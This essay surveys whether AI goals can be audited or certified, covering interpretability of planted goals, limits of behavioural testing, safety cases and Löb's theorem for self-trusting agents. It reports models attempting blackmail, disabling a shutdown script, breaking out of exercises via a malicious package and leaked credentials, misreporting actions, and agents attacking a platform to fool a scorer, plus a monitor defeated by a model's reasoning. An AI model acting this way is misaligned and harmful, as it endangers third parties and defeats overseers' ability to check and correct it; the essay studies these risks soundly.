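In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people can find an unknown goal in a language model. They used extra training to give the model a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know what it was tried to find it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. This kind of test is closer to the real problem than the Sokoban work, because the investigators did not know which concept to look for.

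However, the auditors knew there was something to find, which gave them a reason to keep looking. The auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know this and has to decide when to stop. If she finds nothing, there may be no hidden goal, or the search may have been poor.

Internal tools have had mixed results in later versions of the game. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent audited models that had hidden behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, and rarely confessed to them. Tools that read activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained in one way, but the rate stayed at around 34 percent on models trained in another. The auditor did best with tools that only helped it question the model.

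*Pando* (2026) tested whether internal tools reveal anything that people couldn't learn by asking the model. It used models that explained their decisions faithfully, gave no explanation, or gave a misleading one. When the explanations were faithful, asking worked at least as well as any internal tool. Internal tools helped only if they could isolate the features that the decision depended on. This weakens the case for using them on honest models, but Wentworth worries about models that mislead people about their goals, and to audit those, the auditor needs to know which features matter.

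Planted goals may also be easier or harder to find than goals that arise by themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary greatly with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool's success would carry over to naturally occurring behaviour.

### Reading words that a model doesn't say

A probe finds only the concept its user chose, and a tool from Anthropic partly avoids this problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a ranked list of words that they make the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

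$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

h_{ℓ,t} stands for the activations at layer ℓ and text position t, and h_{final,t'} for those at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. 𝔼 averages this over positions and 1,000 passages of text, which removes effects specific to one passage. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary, so nobody has to choose the words in advance.

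The paper argues that these patterns work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe holds a person's conscious thoughts, though it takes no position on whether the model has experiences. According to Anthropic's summary, when researchers suppressed the patterns, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

The researchers used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where the model has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The list included "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggested that the model recognized the scenario as a test.

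To see whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, they deleted the patterns for about thirty such words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs without the deletion, but did so in 13 of 180 runs with it. In most of the altered runs it still refused, often saying that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation.

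This is one of the strongest results for interpretability, because the intervention exposed a tendency that did not appear in the model's ordinary behaviour. But the words themselves were poor predictors of what the model would do. "Leverage" was on the list before the model had written anything, yet the model never attempted blackmail in the unaltered runs. Even people who would never blackmail anyone would notice the opportunity in those emails. The lens seems to show which ideas a model is using, but a person still has to work out whether the model is considering, rejecting or acting on them.

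The lens also produced suggestive words for two models with planted misbehaviour. "Reward" and "bias" appeared for a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code. The researchers don't claim that all harmful reasoning would show up this way, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the workspace. The basic lens also covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single unit, usually a word or part of one.

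### Wentworth's answer and the pragmatic one

Wentworth thinks people need to know what an optimizer is before they can search a trained system for one, so *Why Agent Foundations?* puts finding the True Names first. Without that knowledge, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the system is safe or she was looking for the wrong thing.

He has also suggested that if a network contains a general process for searching for ways to reach a target, people could find where it holds the target and substitute one of their own. The maze experiment did a crude version of this, using a single edit to send the mouse somewhere else. But the network had no single place that held its target, the mouse sometimes ignored the new one, and the researchers knew they had missed some of the mechanism. To redirect a powerful system safely, people would need to know that they had found all of its search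 process. A theory of search might let them check this, but no existing theory does.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind takes the opposite view. The team tried for years to reverse-engineer networks completely, but *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why it has largely given this up in favour of methods it can test on present models. Its researchers now choose a long-term aim, such as detecting hidden goals in future systems, and then find a proxy task that gives clear feedback today. They consider a proxy task good if succeeding at it would convince them that they were closer to the aim.

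The team draws this lesson partly from its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how exactly they reproduced a network's activations, but in hindsight it couldn't say what a better score meant. It learned much more from practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from autoencoder patterns would perform better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

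One of the team's cases shows how researchers can settle a question about goals without defining the word. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that, according to its instructions, would shut down when it asked for the next problem. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. This could have reflected a drive to survive, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Like moving the cheese, this change created a situation in which two explanations predicted different behaviour, so the researchers didn't need a theory of self-preservation.

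This works well when people can think of the rival explanations and believe what the model writes. The essay warns that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. For example, a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it should lie would do well on a test made of such cases and miss real deception. A better choice of task can fix that flaw, but Wentworth worries about flaws that people don't know how to look for. The team considers full reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks, but doesn't say it should stop.

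### A goal that nobody planted

The two views imply different results for an ordinary model in which no one has planted a goal. To test them, auditors would examine the model's internals, write down what they think it pursues, and predict what it will do in new settings. Some of these settings would put that goal in conflict with the developers' intentions, and in others the model's usual methods would no longer work. A second team would run the tests. *Would this change your answer?* already scores interpretability tools in a similar way, by measuring how much better an AI predictor does with each tool than without it.

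The studies so far don't pass this test. Mini and colleagues reached 82.4 percent accuracy using distances in the maze, not the network's internals, which they used to control the mouse. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment came closer, since it found a willingness to blackmail that nobody had planted. But it used a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, and the researchers did not name a goal and use it to predict the model's behaviour in other situations.

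If auditors using today's rough concepts could repeatedly find a system's goals, premise 2 would be much weaker as a claim about checking systems. Repeated failure would not show that Wentworth is right, because the tools might be too crude. He would have better evidence if two teams used the same tools on the same network with different definitions of a goal, and only one team's predictions came true.

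## Whether behavioural tests can certify alignment without an explanation of the system

Auditors can't yet read an ordinary model's goals from its internals, so companies rely heavily on behavioural tests, which cover only what a system does or says on chosen inputs. The firm with the travel assistant might run it on 10,000 simulated bookings and check each one for charges to strangers.

If the assistant bills a stranger even once, the firm has found a fault. If it does so occasionally, the firm can estimate how often it will happen with similar bookings. Premises 1 to 5 are consistent with both uses of testing. But the firm would most like to certify how the assistant will behave in situations unlike any of the 10,000, for instance after it gains control of the company's bank account. The dispute is about whether anyone can do that without explaining why the system behaves as it does.

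### What ten thousand clean trials show

Suppose the assistant handles all 10,000 bookings correctly. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If it fails in a fraction p of bookings and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

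The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the assistant handles a million bookings a day, it could still bill 300 strangers daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the firm would need three million trials without a failure, unless it used one of the methods for estimating rare failures with fewer trials, which are discussed under worst-case reasoning.

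The trials also have to be independent. If the firm ran 100 scenarios 100 times each, and each scenario always turned out the same way, it would have only 100 independent trials and a bound of 3 percent. Alignment tests can be much smaller. Anthropic ran twelve scenarios five times each to measure what it calls biased reasoning, a model's habit of reading evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. It used the test to compare models, not to certify them. A model that passed all sixty runs would have a bound of about 5 percent if the runs were independent, and about 22 percent if only the twelve scenarios counted.

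The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A firm can stretch it a little if it knows how the two settings differ. Let q_test(x) be how often a situation x comes up in the tests, and q_use(x) how often it comes up with customers. If the assistant treats the same situation the same way in both places, then

$$p_{\text{use}} \le w \, p_{\text{test}}, \qquad w = \max_x \frac{q_{\text{use}}(x)}{q_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

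If the tests show a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000, and no situation is more than ten times as common among customers as in the tests, then the failure rate among customers is at most ten times higher, or 3 in 1,000. If customers bring a situation that the tests never included, this calculation gives no limit on the failure rate, and running more of the same tests wouldn't provide one.

### A situation nobody had tested

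In 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the exercises connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines, all probably security firms' scanners, installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a firm's live database.

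Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other cases as severe, a rate of fewer than one incident in 100 million. But when Anthropic built a similar exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The first rate is low mainly because the situation almost never arose, so it is weak evidence of what the model does when the situation does arise.

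Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed this. The company had never run an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain. It calls building tests that are representative of a system's behaviour in use "an open research problem".

The incidents are good evidence that passing tests doesn't certify how a system will behave in situations unlike those tested. They also show that tests are useful once people know which situation to test. In the same exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, a clear improvement that Anthropic could measure without knowing its cause.

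### Models that notice the test

The formula for extending the bound assumed that the assistant responds to a situation the same way in a test as in use. That assumption can fail if a model recognizes that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, attempted blackmail only after researchers suppressed the internal patterns it seemed to use to recognize tests. A developer who looked only at its unaltered behaviour would have been too optimistic.

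Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30 percent figure may overstate what they would do to real systems. But Mythos 5 also described its environment as simulated when it was on the real internet. Testers therefore can't assume that a test makes a model look safer than it is, or that it makes the model look more dangerous.

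Asking the model what it believes would not reliably correct for this, because Mythos 5's statements were a poor guide. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly said so in about 1 percent of its steps. At one point in the transcript, added signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the permitted area stayed at about 45 percent. Only telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading its package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22 percent of replays.

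### The same behaviour from opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) contains the main theoretical result against the hope that enough observation would reveal what a system wants, and that this knowledge would carry over to new situations. The paper is about whether an AI system could work out what people want by watching them. But its mathematics represents a person only as a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, so the result also applies to people watching an AI system.

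"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides an explanation of a policy π into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

Suppose the travel assistant always books the cheapest flight. It might want to save money and always choose the best action by that standard. It might want to waste money and always choose the worst action by its own standard. Or it might want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation could not separate these explanations. Every reward function fits every policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces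 that policy.

People usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length K of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that the absurd ones are about as simple as any explanation can be. Given any explanation that fits, a program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into an absurd explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, together with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. So for every pair (p, R) that fits,

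$$K(\text{absurd explanation}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where c is the length of those few extra lines. The perverse explanation is even easier to build, because it only requires a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone's goals from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how irrational someone is, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The theorems depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

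In this idealized setting, the observer could predict everything the assistant does without knowing its goal. But the two explanations predict different behaviour once the planner changes. If further training made the assistant better at getting what it wants, one that wants to save money would find cheaper trips, while one that wants to waste money would stop failing and book the most expensive flights. Real testers know less than this observer, because they see only a sample of the policy, and two explanations that agree on the sample can disagree anywhere else. Demski's example is more worrying than an assistant that always fails to waste money, because a system that wants what its developers intend and one that wants good marks could both pass every test.

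People can work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann say this must depend on shared "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient. Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices already assumes that an agent pursues its goal with only occasional mistakes. It is less clear which assumptions suit a trained network. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also concerns behaviour alone, so interpretability might still distinguish a system that plans from one that follows a fixed rule.

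### Tests that stopped a release

The best recent case for testing came at the end of September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's testers saw the model behave more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name.

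OpenAI didn't need a theory of agency to find these faults. Testers can compare a model's report with a log of its actions and check whether it asked before going further. The company also seems to have had a rough idea of the cause. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorized things.

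The case is evidence that tests built on everyday concepts can be useful, and it shows that a company will sometimes act on their results to its own disadvantage. But GPT-6.1 Astra visibly failed its tests. A model with equally bad tendencies that behaved well during testing would probably have reached the public, so the case doesn't show how far a pass can be trusted. GPT-6 Astra, which has already been released, is a reason for caution, because Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations.

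### Motives from written reasoning

Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators a kind of evidence between behavioural tests and inspection of the network. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

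*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reached a different conclusion after studying the agents' reasoning. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that the test asked them to capture. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a string in a forbidden way. Most of the attack therefore seems to have been aimed at learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) lists less common reasons, including finding solutions to specific tasks and obtaining credentials.

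Removing the answers from Hugging Face would deter an agent that wanted answers, but not one that was looking for clues about the scorer. Investigators could not have told from the break-in alone which motive the agent had, but its written reasoning revealed both a goal and a false belief. By Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, though, what an agent writes is also part of its behaviour. To infer a motive from it, investigators have to assume that an agent acts on roughly the reasons it writes down.

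Anthropic relied on that assumption in July, when it explained its own incidents by saying that the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had since found, for example, that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when told that they were private, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

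Wijk and colleagues list several weaknesses in their own evidence. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some had lied. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, although the fakes that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The finding about the scorer seems fairly safe, because it also explains why agents kept attacking after they had the strings. Greenblatt's other finding, that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, is less secure, because that motive is what a sympathetic reader would be most likely to miss.

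The investigators also couldn't question the internal model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. A forum commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose and what the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances. An investigator would need to answer those questions to predict behaviour in other kinds of situation.

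METR had asked for an inquiry of that kind before the investigation began. As The Decoder describes it, investigators would try to find out which motives drove the misbehaviour and how training had produced them. They would run the models themselves in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. METR's proposal uses the word "motives" without first requiring an exact definition.

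### Safety cases

Test results don't establish how far a developer may rely on them, so someone has to argue for that separately. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers became interested in them.

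To make a safety case for the travel assistant, the firm would start with a specific claim, such as that the assistant won't charge strangers when it books trips on the firm's website. It would then break the claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. It could argue that the assistant has no access to other people's accounts, that a monitor would block an improper charge, or that the assistant wouldn't attempt one. A critic could attack any of these steps. A safety case applies only in a given context, so the firm would need a new argument if it later gave the assistant a company bank account.

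Only the claim about what the assistant would attempt depends on its goals. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended, and it found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A safety case could rely on barriers like these without a theory of agency.

But developers also need evidence that barriers work, and a model's reasoning can affect that evidence. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50 percent. As systems become more capable, developers have more reason to ask whether a system could defeat the barrier,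 and they have to rely more on the claim that it wouldn't try.

Companies may soon have to make such arguments to governments. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was tightening its internal controls and, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports, rewriting its safety rules. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such a law would have to specify what evidence companies must provide. If it required only test results, a company could comply without explaining why good results should hold outside the tests. Requiring safety cases would force companies to write that explanation down, though regulators would still have to judge whether it was any good.

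### What kind of explanation would be enough

Engineers regularly certify things for conditions they haven't tested. An engineer who has loaded a steel bridge beam with ten tonnes may be confident that it will hold twelve, because she knows how steel deforms and roughly when it stops springing back. That knowledge lets her judge which differences between the test and the real bridge matter.

Researchers already have small explanations of this kind for AI systems. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum. If so, a developer could predict, even for untested tasks, that an instruction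 at the start of a ten-hour task offers little protection.

Anthropic also has a tentative explanation for a different risk. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed tasks attacked in 38 percent of runs. This suggests which kinds of training to avoid, but it isn't a full explanation. Anthropic also found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

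These explanations cover factors that someone thought to vary. A more capable system might find options that its developers never considered, and they would then need to know its goal in choosing among them. Knowing one system's goal is different from having a general theory of goals. People work out the goals of friends and colleagues without such a theory, using the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

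Researchers could plant goals in AI models and test whether candidate assumptions for inferring goals from behaviour lead to the right goal and to correct predictions in new settings. This would be ordinary experimental work, and success would weaken premise 4. A defender of the argument could answer that an assumption that works for weak models might fail for a model that understands how investigators infer goals and can change its behaviour to mislead them. Developers would therefore need a reason to expect the assumption to hold for more capable models. A theory of agency might provide one, as might a well-tested account of how training shapes networks, if that account covered the kind of training the powerful system had received.

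## Self-reference and whether an AI can trust the systems it builds

So far, people have decided whether to trust AI systems. If AI systems start to build other AI systems, they may have to decide this too. Suppose the travel assistant can write a better version of itself and hand its customers over to it. An assistant that wants to save them money should do so only if it has good reason to think that the new version will want the same thing. The forum glossary entry *tiling agents* describes the problem as how the original agent can trust that the agents it creates, and those that they create in turn, will keep goals similar to its own.

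By 2012, researchers at MIRI were trying to work out whether an AI can trust the systems it builds if it acts only when it can prove that an action is good. They found that a theorem of logic blocks the obvious answer. Beth's "tiling positions" in the rocket dialogue stand for this problem. The strongest version of the claim is that people have to solve the problem before they can expect a self-improving AI to stay aligned.

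### An agent that acts on proofs

Let T be a theory, meaning a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for arithmetic. T also includes facts about the world, so it can prove statements such as "booking this fare saves the customer money and charges nobody else". The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is good.

Now the agent considers building a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule but searches much faster. It can't list the successor's future actions, because finding them is what the successor is for. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", which says that any useful account of trust has to allow for this. The agent therefore has to reason from the successor's general rule:

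1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is good.
2. If T proves that an action is good, it is good.
3. So whatever the successor does will be good.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 looks harmless, since the agent already relies on T for everything it does. But the agent acts only on proofs in T, so T has to prove step 2 as well. If □φ stands for "T proves φ" and ⊢ for "proves", the agent needs

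$$T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every φ of the form "action a is good". In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

So T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. To approve the successor in this way, the agent would need to prove that every possible action is good, including charging a stranger, and a theory that proved this could not help it choose between actions.

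### Why Löb's theorem holds

Suppose T proves □φ → φ. The proof uses Kurt Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences out of arithmetic to write a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then φ".

If T proves L, it also proves "T proves L", because T can check its own proofs. Combining this with L, the sentence "if T proves L, then φ", gives a proof of φ in T. So if T proves L, then T proves φ, and T is strong enough to prove this implication itself. By assumption, T also proves that if it proves φ, then φ. T therefore proves "if T proves L, then φ", which is L. Since T has proved L, it also proves "T proves L", and φ follows.

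Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent, and T can prove it only if T is inconsistent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses this case to show that a sufficiently strong deductive system that trusts all its own proofs is inconsistent.

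In one forum discussion, a sceptic proposed requiring a proof of safety for every modification. This would exclude safe changes that have no proof, but the sceptic didn't think that was very restrictive. The reply, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, points out that MIRI started from this strategy, and that the rule excludes far more than the occasional safe but unprovable change. It excludes any successor that follows the same rule and whose actions the agent can't foresee, which covers nearly every successor worth building.

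### Ever weaker theories

An agent can still trust a theory weaker than its own. Suppose T₁ consists of a theory T₀ plus, for each sentence φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem allows this because no theory in the sequence has such axioms about itself. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈.

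After a hundred generations, the assistant uses T₀ and can't approve any successor that reasons as it does. If it rewrote itself every day, it would reach this point in a little over three months. Each generation would also be able to prove less than the one before, even as the assistant got faster.

Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end. Logicians can combine all the numbered theories into a single theory, T_ω, which justifies trusting each of them. An agent that uses T_ω could choose a successor that uses T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ or any other numbered theory, but each later successor must then use a lower-numbered one. Logicians can continue the list far beyond T_ω, but any descending sequence of theories still ends after finitely many steps.

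The forum essay *escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that the difficulty disappears once an agent has beliefs about its logic as well as beliefs within it. The agent must already assume that its own proofs describe the world correctly, so it can extend the same confidence to proofs in that logic from any other source. The objection is that this repeats the step from T₀ to T₁, producing a new system that trusts the old logic but not itself. Such an agent can hand over to agents that use the old logic, but not to an agent like itself.

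### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released a draft paper on the problem in 2013, announced as *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the second in a series on open problems in "friendly AI". The paper models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, in a pattern that repeats like floor tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle.

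One method, which came from Benja Fallenstein, replaces the countdown with an unknown number κ. Every agent in the line uses the same theory, which says only that κ is some whole number. The agent's aim is that nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps, and its theory contains a weakened rule of trust:

$$\Box\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \bigl(\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\bigr)$$

If the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may believe the same statement about κ − 1. So if the successor acts only on proofs that its actions are safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that they are safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, which gives the parent the κ steps it needs, and the successor can reason the same way about its own successor. The drawback is that each agent has a strange goal, because it cares about a finite future and doesn't know how long that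 future is.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can think its successor is very likely to be right without contradicting the theorem.

The most developed theory of this kind is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues. It describes an algorithm for logical uncertainty, such as doubt about a distant digit of pi. The algorithm works like a market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for a growing list of logical statements, and these prices serve as its probabilities. The prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept being wrong in a way that a simple program could spot, some trader would profit without limit, so such errors must disappear in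 the long run.

This also applies to statements about the algorithm's own future prices. If a trader could predict that tomorrow's price for a statement would be higher, the trader would buy today and sell tomorrow. In the paper's words, logical inductors "already expect today what they expect to expect tomorrow". The result on self-trust says roughly that

$$\mathbb{P}_n\bigl(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p$$

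where ℙₙ gives the probabilities on day n and f(n) is a later day. On the information that it will later be more than 90 percent sure of φ, the algorithm is at least about 90 percent sure of φ now. This is a probabilistic version of "if T proves φ, then φ", the statement that T couldn't prove.

The inductor gets this result only because it can estimate its future probabilities only with limited precision. Consider the sentence "tomorrow, the probability of this sentence will be below 50 percent". If the inductor could be certain today that tomorrow's probability would be 50 percent or more, it would have to treat the sentence as false, however high that probability was going to be. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* notes that logical inductors therefore lack exact self-trust, and that it isn't even desirable. Limited precision avoids the paradox because tomorrow's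 probability is then too close to 50 percent for the inductor to determine which side it is on.

This is an advance, since the inductor trusts its own reasoning without contradiction. But the result shows only that an algorithm can trust its own later beliefs. It doesn't cover what an agent wants or does, and it holds in the long run, with no guarantee for any particular day.

### Demski's work on trust

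Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it doesn't prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves in this sense.

Many agents would want to rewrite themselves because of how they make decisions. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). After heads, paying only loses money, so the usual decision theories advise against it. An agent that follows one of these theories would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this problem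 by choosing what the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

Demski and colleagues prove their simplest theorem for a version of UDT that chooses its plan for every situation at once. They assume that how well the agent does depends only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks. Suppose a robot could use a soldering iron to rewire itself to refuse bribes. It would do just as well by pretending to rewire itself and then refusing bribes. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is an equally good plan without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

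Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that plans everything in one huge calculation never has to trust a later self. A more realistic version of UDT chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. They imagine an agent that chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other self will choose red with probability q, its expected payoff is 5q dollars for red and 10(1 − q) dollars for green. It therefore chooses red whenever q is above two-thirds, although choosing green both times would pay twice as much, which gives it a reason to modify itself.

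Their best theorem covers the second version. The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same rule as its present ones, but it doesn't know what they will be, as the Vingean Principle requires. The theorem assumes that there are no coordination traps like the one with the buttons, and that a self-modification can change the response to only one situation. It also assumes, in effect, that the agent knows how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the assumption nearly violates the principle.

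The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* are an attempt to weaken that assumption. They show that an error in the agent's knowledge of its later choice passes into the final result without growing. But this guarantees stability only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, which the notes do not show.

Demski and colleagues would like to replace the assumption with a theory like logical induction, but haven't managed to. UDT relies on an agent's initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. Demski and Martín Soto tried earlier to combine the two. They produced a version of UDT that Demski and his co-authors call "not a very good one", but no tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues expect even the theorem they now hope for to be "woefully unrealistic".

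### The Gödel machine

Ten years before the tiling paper, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that uses proofs to improve itself. It starts with an ordinary method for acting, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function. The searcher looks for a rewrite that it can prove would yield more utility, if made immediately, than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the program makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

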